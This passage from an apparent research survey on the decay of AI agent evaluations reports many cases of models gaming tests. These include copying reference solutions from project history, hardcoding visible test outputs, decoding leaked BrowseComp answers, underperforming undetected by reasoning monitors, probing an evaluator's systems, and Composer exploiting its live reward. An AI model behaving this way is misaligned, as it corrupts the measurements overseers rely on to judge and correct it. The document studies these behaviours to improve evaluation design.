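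Distinguishing violations from other unearned passes matters when choosing a remedy. In one violation, the prompt revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent made up a number that produced a result starting with those characters. In another run, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in the wrong file, and the verifier passed it anyway. Luo and colleagues labelled that pass unearned but did not accuse the agent of cheating, because the error was in the verifier.

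On SWE-Bench Pro, violations rose steeply and then almost disappeared:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Confirmed violations (95% interval) | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% (15–38%) | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% (60–84%) | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% (4–25%) | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% (1–7%) | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% (59–76%) | 70% |
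| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% (0–4%) | 4% |

Most of the violations involved reading the reference solution in the project's history. On the other four benchmarks, violation rates never exceeded 13%, and the newest models did not always have lower rates. For example, Fable 5.1 had two violations on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Fable 5 had one. The large rise and fall therefore came mainly from one kind of loophole on one benchmark.

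The rates cover only tasks that a model passed, so a hard task drops out of the calculation if a newer model stops copying the solution and fails it. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues also compared the models on only the 36 tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67%, against 11% for Fable 5.1, so this selection effect explains only about 7 points of the fall in the violation rate.

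The ordinary score ranks these two models in the opposite order from a count of violation-free passes. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks in Scale AI's sample and Fable 5.1 passed 36, but only 13 of Fable 5's passes were free of violations, compared with 32 of Fable 5.1's. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is the better programmer, because Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the tasks on which it copied the answer.

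The human check of the audit was small. Two of the paper's authors labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31 of them when they used all three labels. One was consistently harsher than the other. The automatic audit matched all 31 agreed labels, but those were probably the easier cases. Even with no errors in 31 runs, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

The samples and settings also differed. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 of its tasks, while Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% in Cursor's open test, so those 104 tasks are probably not typical of the benchmark. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and Fable 5 had one. Because a single bad attempt made a task count as a violation, the extra attempts make the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 look smaller than it was. Luo and colleagues did not give all models the same access to project history and the web.

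### How to count a run that cheated

A score may remain uncertain even after an evaluator has found the cheating. METR (2026) faced this problem when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
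|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this is too harsh if the model could have done the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

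### Loopholes that exist and loopholes that models use

Audits of past runs can find only the loopholes that agents have already used. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, searched for loopholes before agents used them. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, list its weaknesses and build an attack that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

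BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. Its attacks achieved near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one attack to work on all of them. Many of the most damaging flaws came from running the agent and the grader in the same environment, or from trusting test results that the agent could alter, and a single flaw of this kind can expose every task in a benchmark.

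Repairs worked well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. After one round of repairs, the original attacks almost always failed. But when Wang and colleagues had BenchJack look for new attacks, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. On the four that improved most, three rounds of attack and repair cut the share to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack, and a stronger system might find one.

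Luo and colleagues also found that blocking a known attack may not be enough. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, they closed off the project history and confirmed that the known attack no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. They had to remove that copy too before new attempts stopped reaching the protected material.

BenchJack's near-perfect scores show that benchmarks can be exploited, but they are weak evidence of how often models cheat without being told to. Nearly every Terminal-Bench task was open to attack, but Luo and colleagues found violations on between 0% and 13% of the tasks they compared on a later version. BenchJack's attacks also didn't predict which loophole models would use most. On SWE-Bench Pro, BenchJack exploited weaknesses in the grading, whereas the models mostly copied solutions from the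 project history.

How often a model cheats also depends on the task. In METR's 2025 tests, which Luo and colleagues cite, o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% of runs on another. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring function in the first set.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's cybersecurity tests, though none had been told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. In one task that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

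These figures count attempts to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it believes no successful cheating has inflated those results. AISI also asked the models about their behaviour, but this was little help in finding cheating because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Shortcuts through tests that agents can see

An agent can also get an undeserved score without finding a leaked answer or touching the grader, by writing a program that passes the tests it can see and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 large programming tasks, from a data-file reader to an operating system. Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the agent can use them without limit. The hidden tests combine the same features the way a real user would.

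Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Claude Code, for example, averaged a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two sets, depending on the search method. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code. In an early version, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the later version because it used only the visible score.

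Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. Although the hidden tests add no new requirements, combining features may be harder, so much of the gap reflects unfinished work.

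Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, whereas newer Claude models had larger drops in Cursor's experiment. These results are compatible because a stronger agent is better both at finding a fix that exists on the web and at writing a complete program when no finished answer is available. The kind of shortcut a benchmark contains therefore determines whether greater ability makes it more or less misleading.

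In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data itself. They gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a public test set and a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general rule, but this didn't help on the hidden test, which contained new users. Across all tasks, judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

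A warning against such shortcuts reduced the average cheating rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut in a large majority of the runs in which they cheated.

Prasad and colleagues built the tasks to contain tempting shortcuts after early trials with an existing research setup had produced no cheating, so the 57.1% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research. Some of the runs are also open to interpretation, because half of the prompts asked only for the best public score, and looking up a known user's history could be a sensible method if the real application had the same users. The runs with the warning are better evidence of misconduct, and judges still classified 54% of those as reward hacking.

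### When a model recognises the test

Most of these shortcuts work whether or not a model recognizes that it is being tested, but a model that does can find others. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 treated an oddly constructed question as suspicious while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. It worked out which benchmark the question came from, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that a score obtained this way partly measures a model's ability to exploit the benchmark.

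After an improved search for such cases, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's published single-agent score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 more unintended solutions in a version with several agents working together. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 right.

Coding tasks can also contain clues that they are tests. Jain describes a task about a bug from 2019 in which the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already solved it, and started looking for the solution. A benchmark made from old public bugs may contain many such clues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for measuring both how well models recognise evaluations and how easy each benchmark is to recognise.

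Even when no answer is available, a model that recognises a test may behave differently, which can distort its score. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that altered a model's reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. A safety test that a model recognises could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

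A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors that read its reasoning detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the result does not show that Astra lowers its scores in normal use.

### Whether the decay can reverse

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had low violation rates, which suggests that new generations of models don't necessarily make agent benchmarks less reliable. AISI also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The studies suggest at least three explanations for the recent fall in violation rates.

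The first is better training. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training data and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. It also tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

Cheating may also have fallen because the test environment changed. If the newer models had less access to project history or the web, they had fewer chances to cheat. Luo and colleagues mention this as a possible cause and do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

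The newer models may also have become better at recognising tests or avoiding detection. Before Astra's release, METR wrote that it was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, but warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in later models could mean they had learned to evade monitoring. OpenAI's system card gives this concern some support, since Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. But copying a solution from a project's history leaves a record in the agent's actions even if its written reasoning does not mention it, so concealed reasoning alone is unlikely to explain why nearly all of those cases disappeared.

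Cursor's method could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could run Fable 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with the same open access, then again with the answers closed off. The older models' scores should drop in the second run. If the newer models' scores stayed the same, they were not relying on leaked answers, and no judge would have to interpret the logs to show this. If the newer models' violations had fallen only because the environment was stricter, they should return under open access. The test would still not rule out that a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

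Repairing a benchmark can reverse some of the damage, but it makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. In Cursor's experiment, Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0% with restricted access, slightly below the 74.7% that Composer 2.5 scored with open access. When both had restricted access, Opus led by 19 points.

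## How production feedback loops wear out evaluations

Blocking leaked answers can make a public benchmark useful again, but companies that sell agents also rely on their own tests. They rewrite and rerun these tests as customers use the product, and the scores can become misleading even if no answers leak and the agent never cheats.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. One pass through the production feedback loop might go like this:

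1. A customer asks to return a pair of shoes after 45 days. The shop's limit is 30 days, but the agent issues a refund anyway.
2. An engineer turns the conversation into a test case, with a copy of the order database and a check that the database shows no refund afterwards.
3. The team changes the agent's prompt, its scaffold or the model's weights. Here it adds a line to the prompt about checking the purchase date.
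4. The harness reruns the whole suite. If the new case passes and nothing else breaks, the team keeps the change. Otherwise it tries another wording.
5. The team releases the new version, and customers run into other failures, which start the next pass.

Anthropic recommends a similar process and suggests that developers draw their first 20 to 50 tasks from the bug tracker and support queue. Tasks that the agent reliably passes then move into a regression suite.

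The score can rise even if the agent gets no better, partly because the tasks started out as failures. Suppose an agent handles late returns correctly 70% of the time, and an engineer turns one of its failures into a test. If the engineer makes a change that has no effect and reruns the test once, the agent has a 70% chance of passing, which would make the change look like a fix. Anthropic's advice to run each task several times helps, provided the team also reruns the old version of the agent.

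A fix can also cause a new failure that the suite doesn't catch. The new line in the prompt may stop refunds on late returns but also make the agent turn away a customer whose shoes arrived broken, and the suite may not test that case. Anthropic faced this problem with web search in Claude.ai. Testing only whether the model searched when it should might have led to a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

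The team also keeps whichever version scores best, which selects partly for luck. With 50 tasks and 100 equally good versions, luck raises the best score by about 13 points, or 4.5 if the versions are near-identical prompts. A team that tries two versions every working day reaches 100 in ten weeks.

Anthropic argues for small suites because early changes tend to have large effects, which a few dozen tasks can detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder suites. A calculation for 50 tasks, where the standard error is about 5.7 points, shows why. If the true accuracies of competing versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, as they might early on, about three quarters of the winner's measured lead over the average version is real. If the standard deviation is 2 points, only about 11% is real. For near-identical prompts, the shares are about 97% and 56%. A team that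 keeps its first suite for too long will therefore choose more and more by luck, even if it doesn't test any more often.

### How production testing differs from academic benchmarking

| | Academic benchmark | Production suite |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often hundreds or thousands of tasks | 20 to 50 tasks at first |
| Reruns | When a developer has a new system to report | Up to several a day, on each change to the agent |
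| Who sees the tasks | Everyone, or only the organisers if the tasks are hidden | The people who change the agent, with full records of its attempts |
| Use of scores in training | Against the rules or the spirit of the test | Sometimes the purpose, when users' reactions serve as rewards |
| What users ask for | No effect on the tasks after release | Moves away from the tasks as the product and its users change |

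The difference is smaller in practice. Developers can run a public benchmark privately as often as they like, and many teams may be tuning their systems to it at once, while only one team tunes to a private suite. A popular public benchmark could therefore be under more total optimization pressure than any company's own tests.

The shop's engineers learn more from each run than a researcher who gets back a single score, because they read the conversations that went wrong and write fixes for them. This helps them find real faults but also gives them more to overfit to.

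### Tests that fall behind the users

A production suite can lose its value even if nobody overfits to it. Pan's *Eval Set Rot* describes two ways this happens. In the first, customers' requests change while the tests stay the same, so the score remains accurate for requests that fewer and fewer people make.

In the second, easy cases pile up, because a clear-cut bug is easier to turn into a test than an ambiguous conversation. Suppose a suite has 40 hard cases, which the agent passes half the time, and 10 easy ones, which it passes 90% of the time. The agent's expected score is 58%. If the team adds 50 more easy cases, the expected score rises to 74%, although the agent hasn't changed.

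Pan writes as a practitioner and doesn't measure how common either problem is, but there is good evidence that users' requests can change quickly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A test suite made from the site's April 2023 prompts would have given those languages too little weight by January 2025.

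### Training Composer on its users' reactions

In the shop's loop, people decide what to change. Cursor has automated that step for its coding model Composer, by training the model on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model.
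2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. The new version takes Cursor's internal tests, including CursorBench, a suite of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, which would allow more than 30 versions a week. Cursor used the method to improve Composer 1.5 and checked the result with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error for these figures.

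The model also found two ways to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, which Composer has to make to read files or run commands. Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The other exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid penalties for risky code by asking the user a clarifying question instead of writing the code. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward did not discourage asking too much, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

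Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and won't put up with it. As they say themselves, this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both of their examples it didn't, and the model earned more reward by being less useful.

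CursorBench might not have revealed the first exploit either, because a model that makes broken calls only on tasks it would have failed anyway gets almost the same score on a pass/fail test.

The suite is under less pressure in this loop than in the shop's, because users' reactions determine how the weights change and CursorBench is used only to reject bad versions. As in the Ladder, a yes or no for each version reveals little about individual tasks. Engineers could still overfit to CursorBench if they studied the full results and adjusted the training in response.

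This kind of check can also miss a gradual decline if it compares each version only with the one before. A loss of 0.3 points per version would be too small to distinguish from noise in any single comparison, but over 33 versions it would add up to about 10 points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well would reveal the decline.

### What a release check can catch

In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) measured how sensitive such a check can be. They used logs of 8,537 conversation turns with 1,136 users from SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team runs.

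Ren and Ahn first split the users into random halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any "regression" between them was a false alarm. A simple test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate on their own. When they grouped the turns by user and recalibrated the thresholds, false alarms fell to 4.5%.

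They then planted faults in one half, such as by blanking out some of the agent's answers. About 3.6% of turns normally failed, and the recalibrated check had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 3.2 points. A new version would have to fail almost twice as often before the check would reliably stop it. The share of users who had to repeat a request would have to rise by 18.1 points to be detected as reliably. At this level of traffic, a long series of slightly worse versions could pass.

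Ren and Ahn also found that return visits were a misleading measure of success. Users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), so a team that rewarded return visits would have rewarded failure. Many users came back to retry the failed request, and once Ren and Ahn excluded these retries, the return rate was no longer higher after failures. Their study shows the limits of a release check, but they didn't track a test suite over time to see whether it wears out.

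### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

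Before the release, OpenAI's own tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

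The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. The expert testers used their own judgement instead, and they were the ones who noticed a problem.

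The case is weaker evidence that tests wear out, since OpenAI's suite had never covered sycophancy. Changing use did play a part. OpenAI writes that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and flattery does more harm there than in a request for a recipe. After the rollback, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

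### A weekend's training at Poolside

Training can also make a public benchmark misleading for one developer within days. The evaluation team at Poolside, a company that makes coding models, describes a training run of its model Laguna M.1 in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin). Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models.

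The team was suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar jump. It found that the agent was reading the reference solution in the project history that came with each task. Poolside removed the history, and the agent began looking for the original project on GitHub. Poolside then blocked GitHub, which was awkward because the harness needed the site to install software. The agent responded by searching web archives and collections of published software packages, though not always successfully. Telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

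This happened without anyone at Poolside picking a variant that scored well by chance, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a pass. Adams and colleagues conclude that rewarding the outcome alone is no longer enough. The loophole had been public since the previous year, so the benchmark had not changed over the weekend, but the model had become better at using the loophole.

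This case shows how quickly training can raise a benchmark score, but no customer or product was involved, so it supports only part of the claim about production loops. It also shows that a developer can catch the problem quickly by comparing several benchmarks, as Poolside did on the Monday morning.

### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models on a public leaderboard using votes from live users. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them that are not ties. With a 50-point lead, it is expected to win about 57% of those votes.

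Singh and colleagues found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the site and then released only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then released a model that took second place.

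The site's operators said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly available version of the model to the site and tightened their rules.

How much a developer gains by picking its best variant is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena, the company that ran the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between variants. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

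The two estimates measure different effects. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure is therefore about right for luck alone. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how well they please voters.

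Singh and colleagues also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. Chance would often produce a gap of 17 points. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of 38 points, which is about twice its standard error. This is some evidence that variants can differ by as much as the simulation assumed, but it comes from a single pair.

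New votes reduce the effect of luck on scores but preserve real differences between variants. LMArena considers this a strength, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds if the variant Arena's voters prefer is also the best one for other purposes. But a variant tailored to the voters' tastes will keep its high score however many votes come in.

To see how far such tailoring can go, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, with another model judging the answers. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on the exam questions in MMLU stayed about the same (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

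LMArena points out that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, because the Arena data might have made the model better at open-ended conversation in general, which a multiple-choice test would not detect. A stronger test would use prompts and human judges from outside Arena.

Arena's steady supply of new prompts only partly protects it from overfitting. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Developers with more models on the site also receive more prompts, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

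Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few companies, while LMArena says that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part.

As of April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. A model that was tested privately now gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. This deals with the luck involved in picking the best-scoring of many variants. But Arena also shares conversation data from private tests to help developers improve their models, so they could still tailor those models to Arena.

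### How production use can keep tests informative

The same loop that wears out a suite can also renew it, because customers supply new tasks every day. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes how Cursor collects tasks for CursorBench with a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Each match gives Cursor a realistic task and a solution that a developer accepted. Cursor refreshes the suite every few months, and by the third version the typical task involved about twice as much code as in the first.

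Cursor's changelog shows how coverage has grown since version 3.0, which covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and finding bugs, version 3.2 added following instructions and advanced tool use, and version 4.0 added long projects. An academic benchmark with fixed tasks could not have been updated in this way as its users' work changed.

Jain reports that CursorBench separates the leading models better than public benchmarks do, and that its ranking more closely matches how models perform with Cursor's users. This is plausible because the tasks come from the same product, but it is the company's account of its own test, on which its own models compete. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's CursorBench result before its public benchmark results. Cursor also publishes rival models' scores, and Epoch AI includes them in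 its collection of benchmark results, so a suite built for internal decisions now also serves as a public ranking.

Private benchmark tasks are hidden from most developers, but they can still reach a model trained on the benchmark owner's data. Many CursorBench tasks come from Cursor's own code, partly so that models will not have seen them. Cursor warns that Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, has an advantage on the suite because its training data accidentally included an earlier copy of that code. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage is.

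Real outcomes can also show that a test suite is out of date. If a new version gains 10 points on the internal tests but makes no difference to customers in an A/B test, the tests are probably no longer measuring what matters. Jain says that live experiments catch versions whose output passes automatic grading but works worse for developers. This check only works if training has not already targeted the outcome being measured, as the GPT-4o case shows. Whether an edit stays in a project is a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because a developer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems later. However, people also keep faults they haven't noticed.

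*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes a way to get some of this information before any customer uses the model. It argues that simulating deployment gives a better estimate of how often a model would misbehave in normal use, because ordinary test suites may not cover everything people will ask for.

Finally, a suite that agents always pass may still be useful. If a reliable agent passes all 50 tasks in a regression suite and a new version breaks 5% of the behaviours that such tasks cover, the chance that at least one task fails is about 92%. If it breaks only 1%, the chance is about 39%. This works only if the agent is consistent, because an agent that passes each task 99% of the time will also fail at least one in about 39% of runs, even when nothing has broken.

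### Whether the loop explains faster decay

No published study appears to have measured whether companies' internal suites decay faster than public benchmarks, so the claim that production loops cause faster decay rests on the mechanism and on individual cases. Pan repeats a survey's figure that error rates on new data rose by about 35% for models left unchanged for six months, but that figure describes the decay of models, not tests.

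The mechanism is sound, and the calculations show that overfitting could amount to several points or more. But they don't show how much overfitting happens in real teams, which may limit it by looking for large improvements, replacing their tasks or checking the results on live users.

Composer's two exploits show that a model can learn to game live rewards, and the Arena experiments show that developers can tailor a model to a particular group of voters. Nobody in either case compared results on a fixed suite with results on fresh tasks as the loop repeated. Composer 2.5 lost about 21 points on SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor blocked access to known fixes, but no evidence links that loss to training on live users. The accounts are also a biased sample, because companies tend to write about failures after they have found and fixed them.

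The cases also don't support the idea that the problem is specific to agents. GPT-4o's sycophancy and the private variants on Arena both involved chatbots whose developers were optimising for the approval of live users. If production loops wear out tests, they should do so for any widely used product. The effect might still be stronger for agents, because they can exploit more parts of the system, as Composer did with its broken tool calls.

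A company that replaces its evaluation tasks every few months never finds out how long the old ones would have lasted. It could test for overfitting by keeping old versions of its scaffold and running every version with the same model, on both the existing suite and new cases collected in the same way and from the same period. If the feedback loop had caused overfitting, the later versions' lead over the earlier ones would be smaller on the new cases.

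## How to design evaluations that stay informative

Each safeguard for an evaluation protects against only some of the ways a score can go wrong. Hiding tasks from developers does not stop an agent from exploiting flaws in the verifier, and a better verifier does not help distinguish between models that have all reached the highest achievable score.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
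| Saturation | Harder tasks, or graded credit where quality varies | Old and new scores need linking | Graded credit separated the leaders on ALE-Bench but not on every benchmark |
| Adaptive overfitting | A sealed set that developers seldom consult | Fewer tasks to learn from | Proofs and simulations, with little data from agent teams |
| Training contamination | New or private tasks | Constant writing, less outside scrutiny | Some models lost up to 8 points on new arithmetic problems; private benchmarks were no less saturated, but the study had only four |
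| Runtime leakage | A sealed environment | Less realism | One agent lost 14 points when Cursor closed off known fixes |
| Reward hacking | Audits of passing runs, stronger verifiers | Expert time | Stricter tests rejected a fifth of the leaders' passes on SWE-bench Verified |
| Changing user requests | Recent tasks | Comparability with earlier scores | The mix of languages on Chatbot Arena changed greatly in two years |

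### Matching the held-out set to the claim

Held-out tasks can fail to reveal overfitting if they are too similar to the visible ones. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those its developers have seen. The paper sorts 33 agent benchmarks by how much generality their creators seemed to claim.

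| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| It solves one fixed kind of problem, such as school arithmetic | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| It does one task even when conditions change, such as booking flights on a redesigned website | Problems under changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| It can do any task in a field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
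| It works across fields | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks met the standard, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to makers who merely said they planned to add a suitable set. Sorting the benchmarks took some guesswork, because many makers had not said how general an agent their benchmark was meant to test.

WebArena's 812 tasks take place on copies of real websites that never change, so an agent can score well using fixed procedures that could break on the real sites. An agent called STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent, using procedures its developers had written for the benchmark's tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address, which would fail if the real site changed its addresses. If a job needs 30 such procedures and each has a 1%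 chance of having broken, the agent will finish only 74% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse the developers of cheating, since the developers aimed to build procedures for tasks known in advance. The score is misleading only as evidence of general skill on the web. Testing on unfamiliar websites would have revealed the problem, but testing on a secret random half of WebArena's tasks might not have, because the same procedures would have worked on many of them.

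### Refreshing the tasks

Dynabench, which researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, was an early attempt to build a benchmark that kept changing. People wrote questions that a current language model got wrong but other people could answer (Kiela et al., 2021). Those questions could then help train a stronger model, which people tried to fool in the next round.

Asking people to write questions that fool a current model keeps a test difficult, but the questions reflect that model's weaknesses. A different model may do better only because its weaknesses are different. Scores from successive rounds of question writing are also hard to compare. The method is harder to use for agents, because an expert can take days to write and check one long task.

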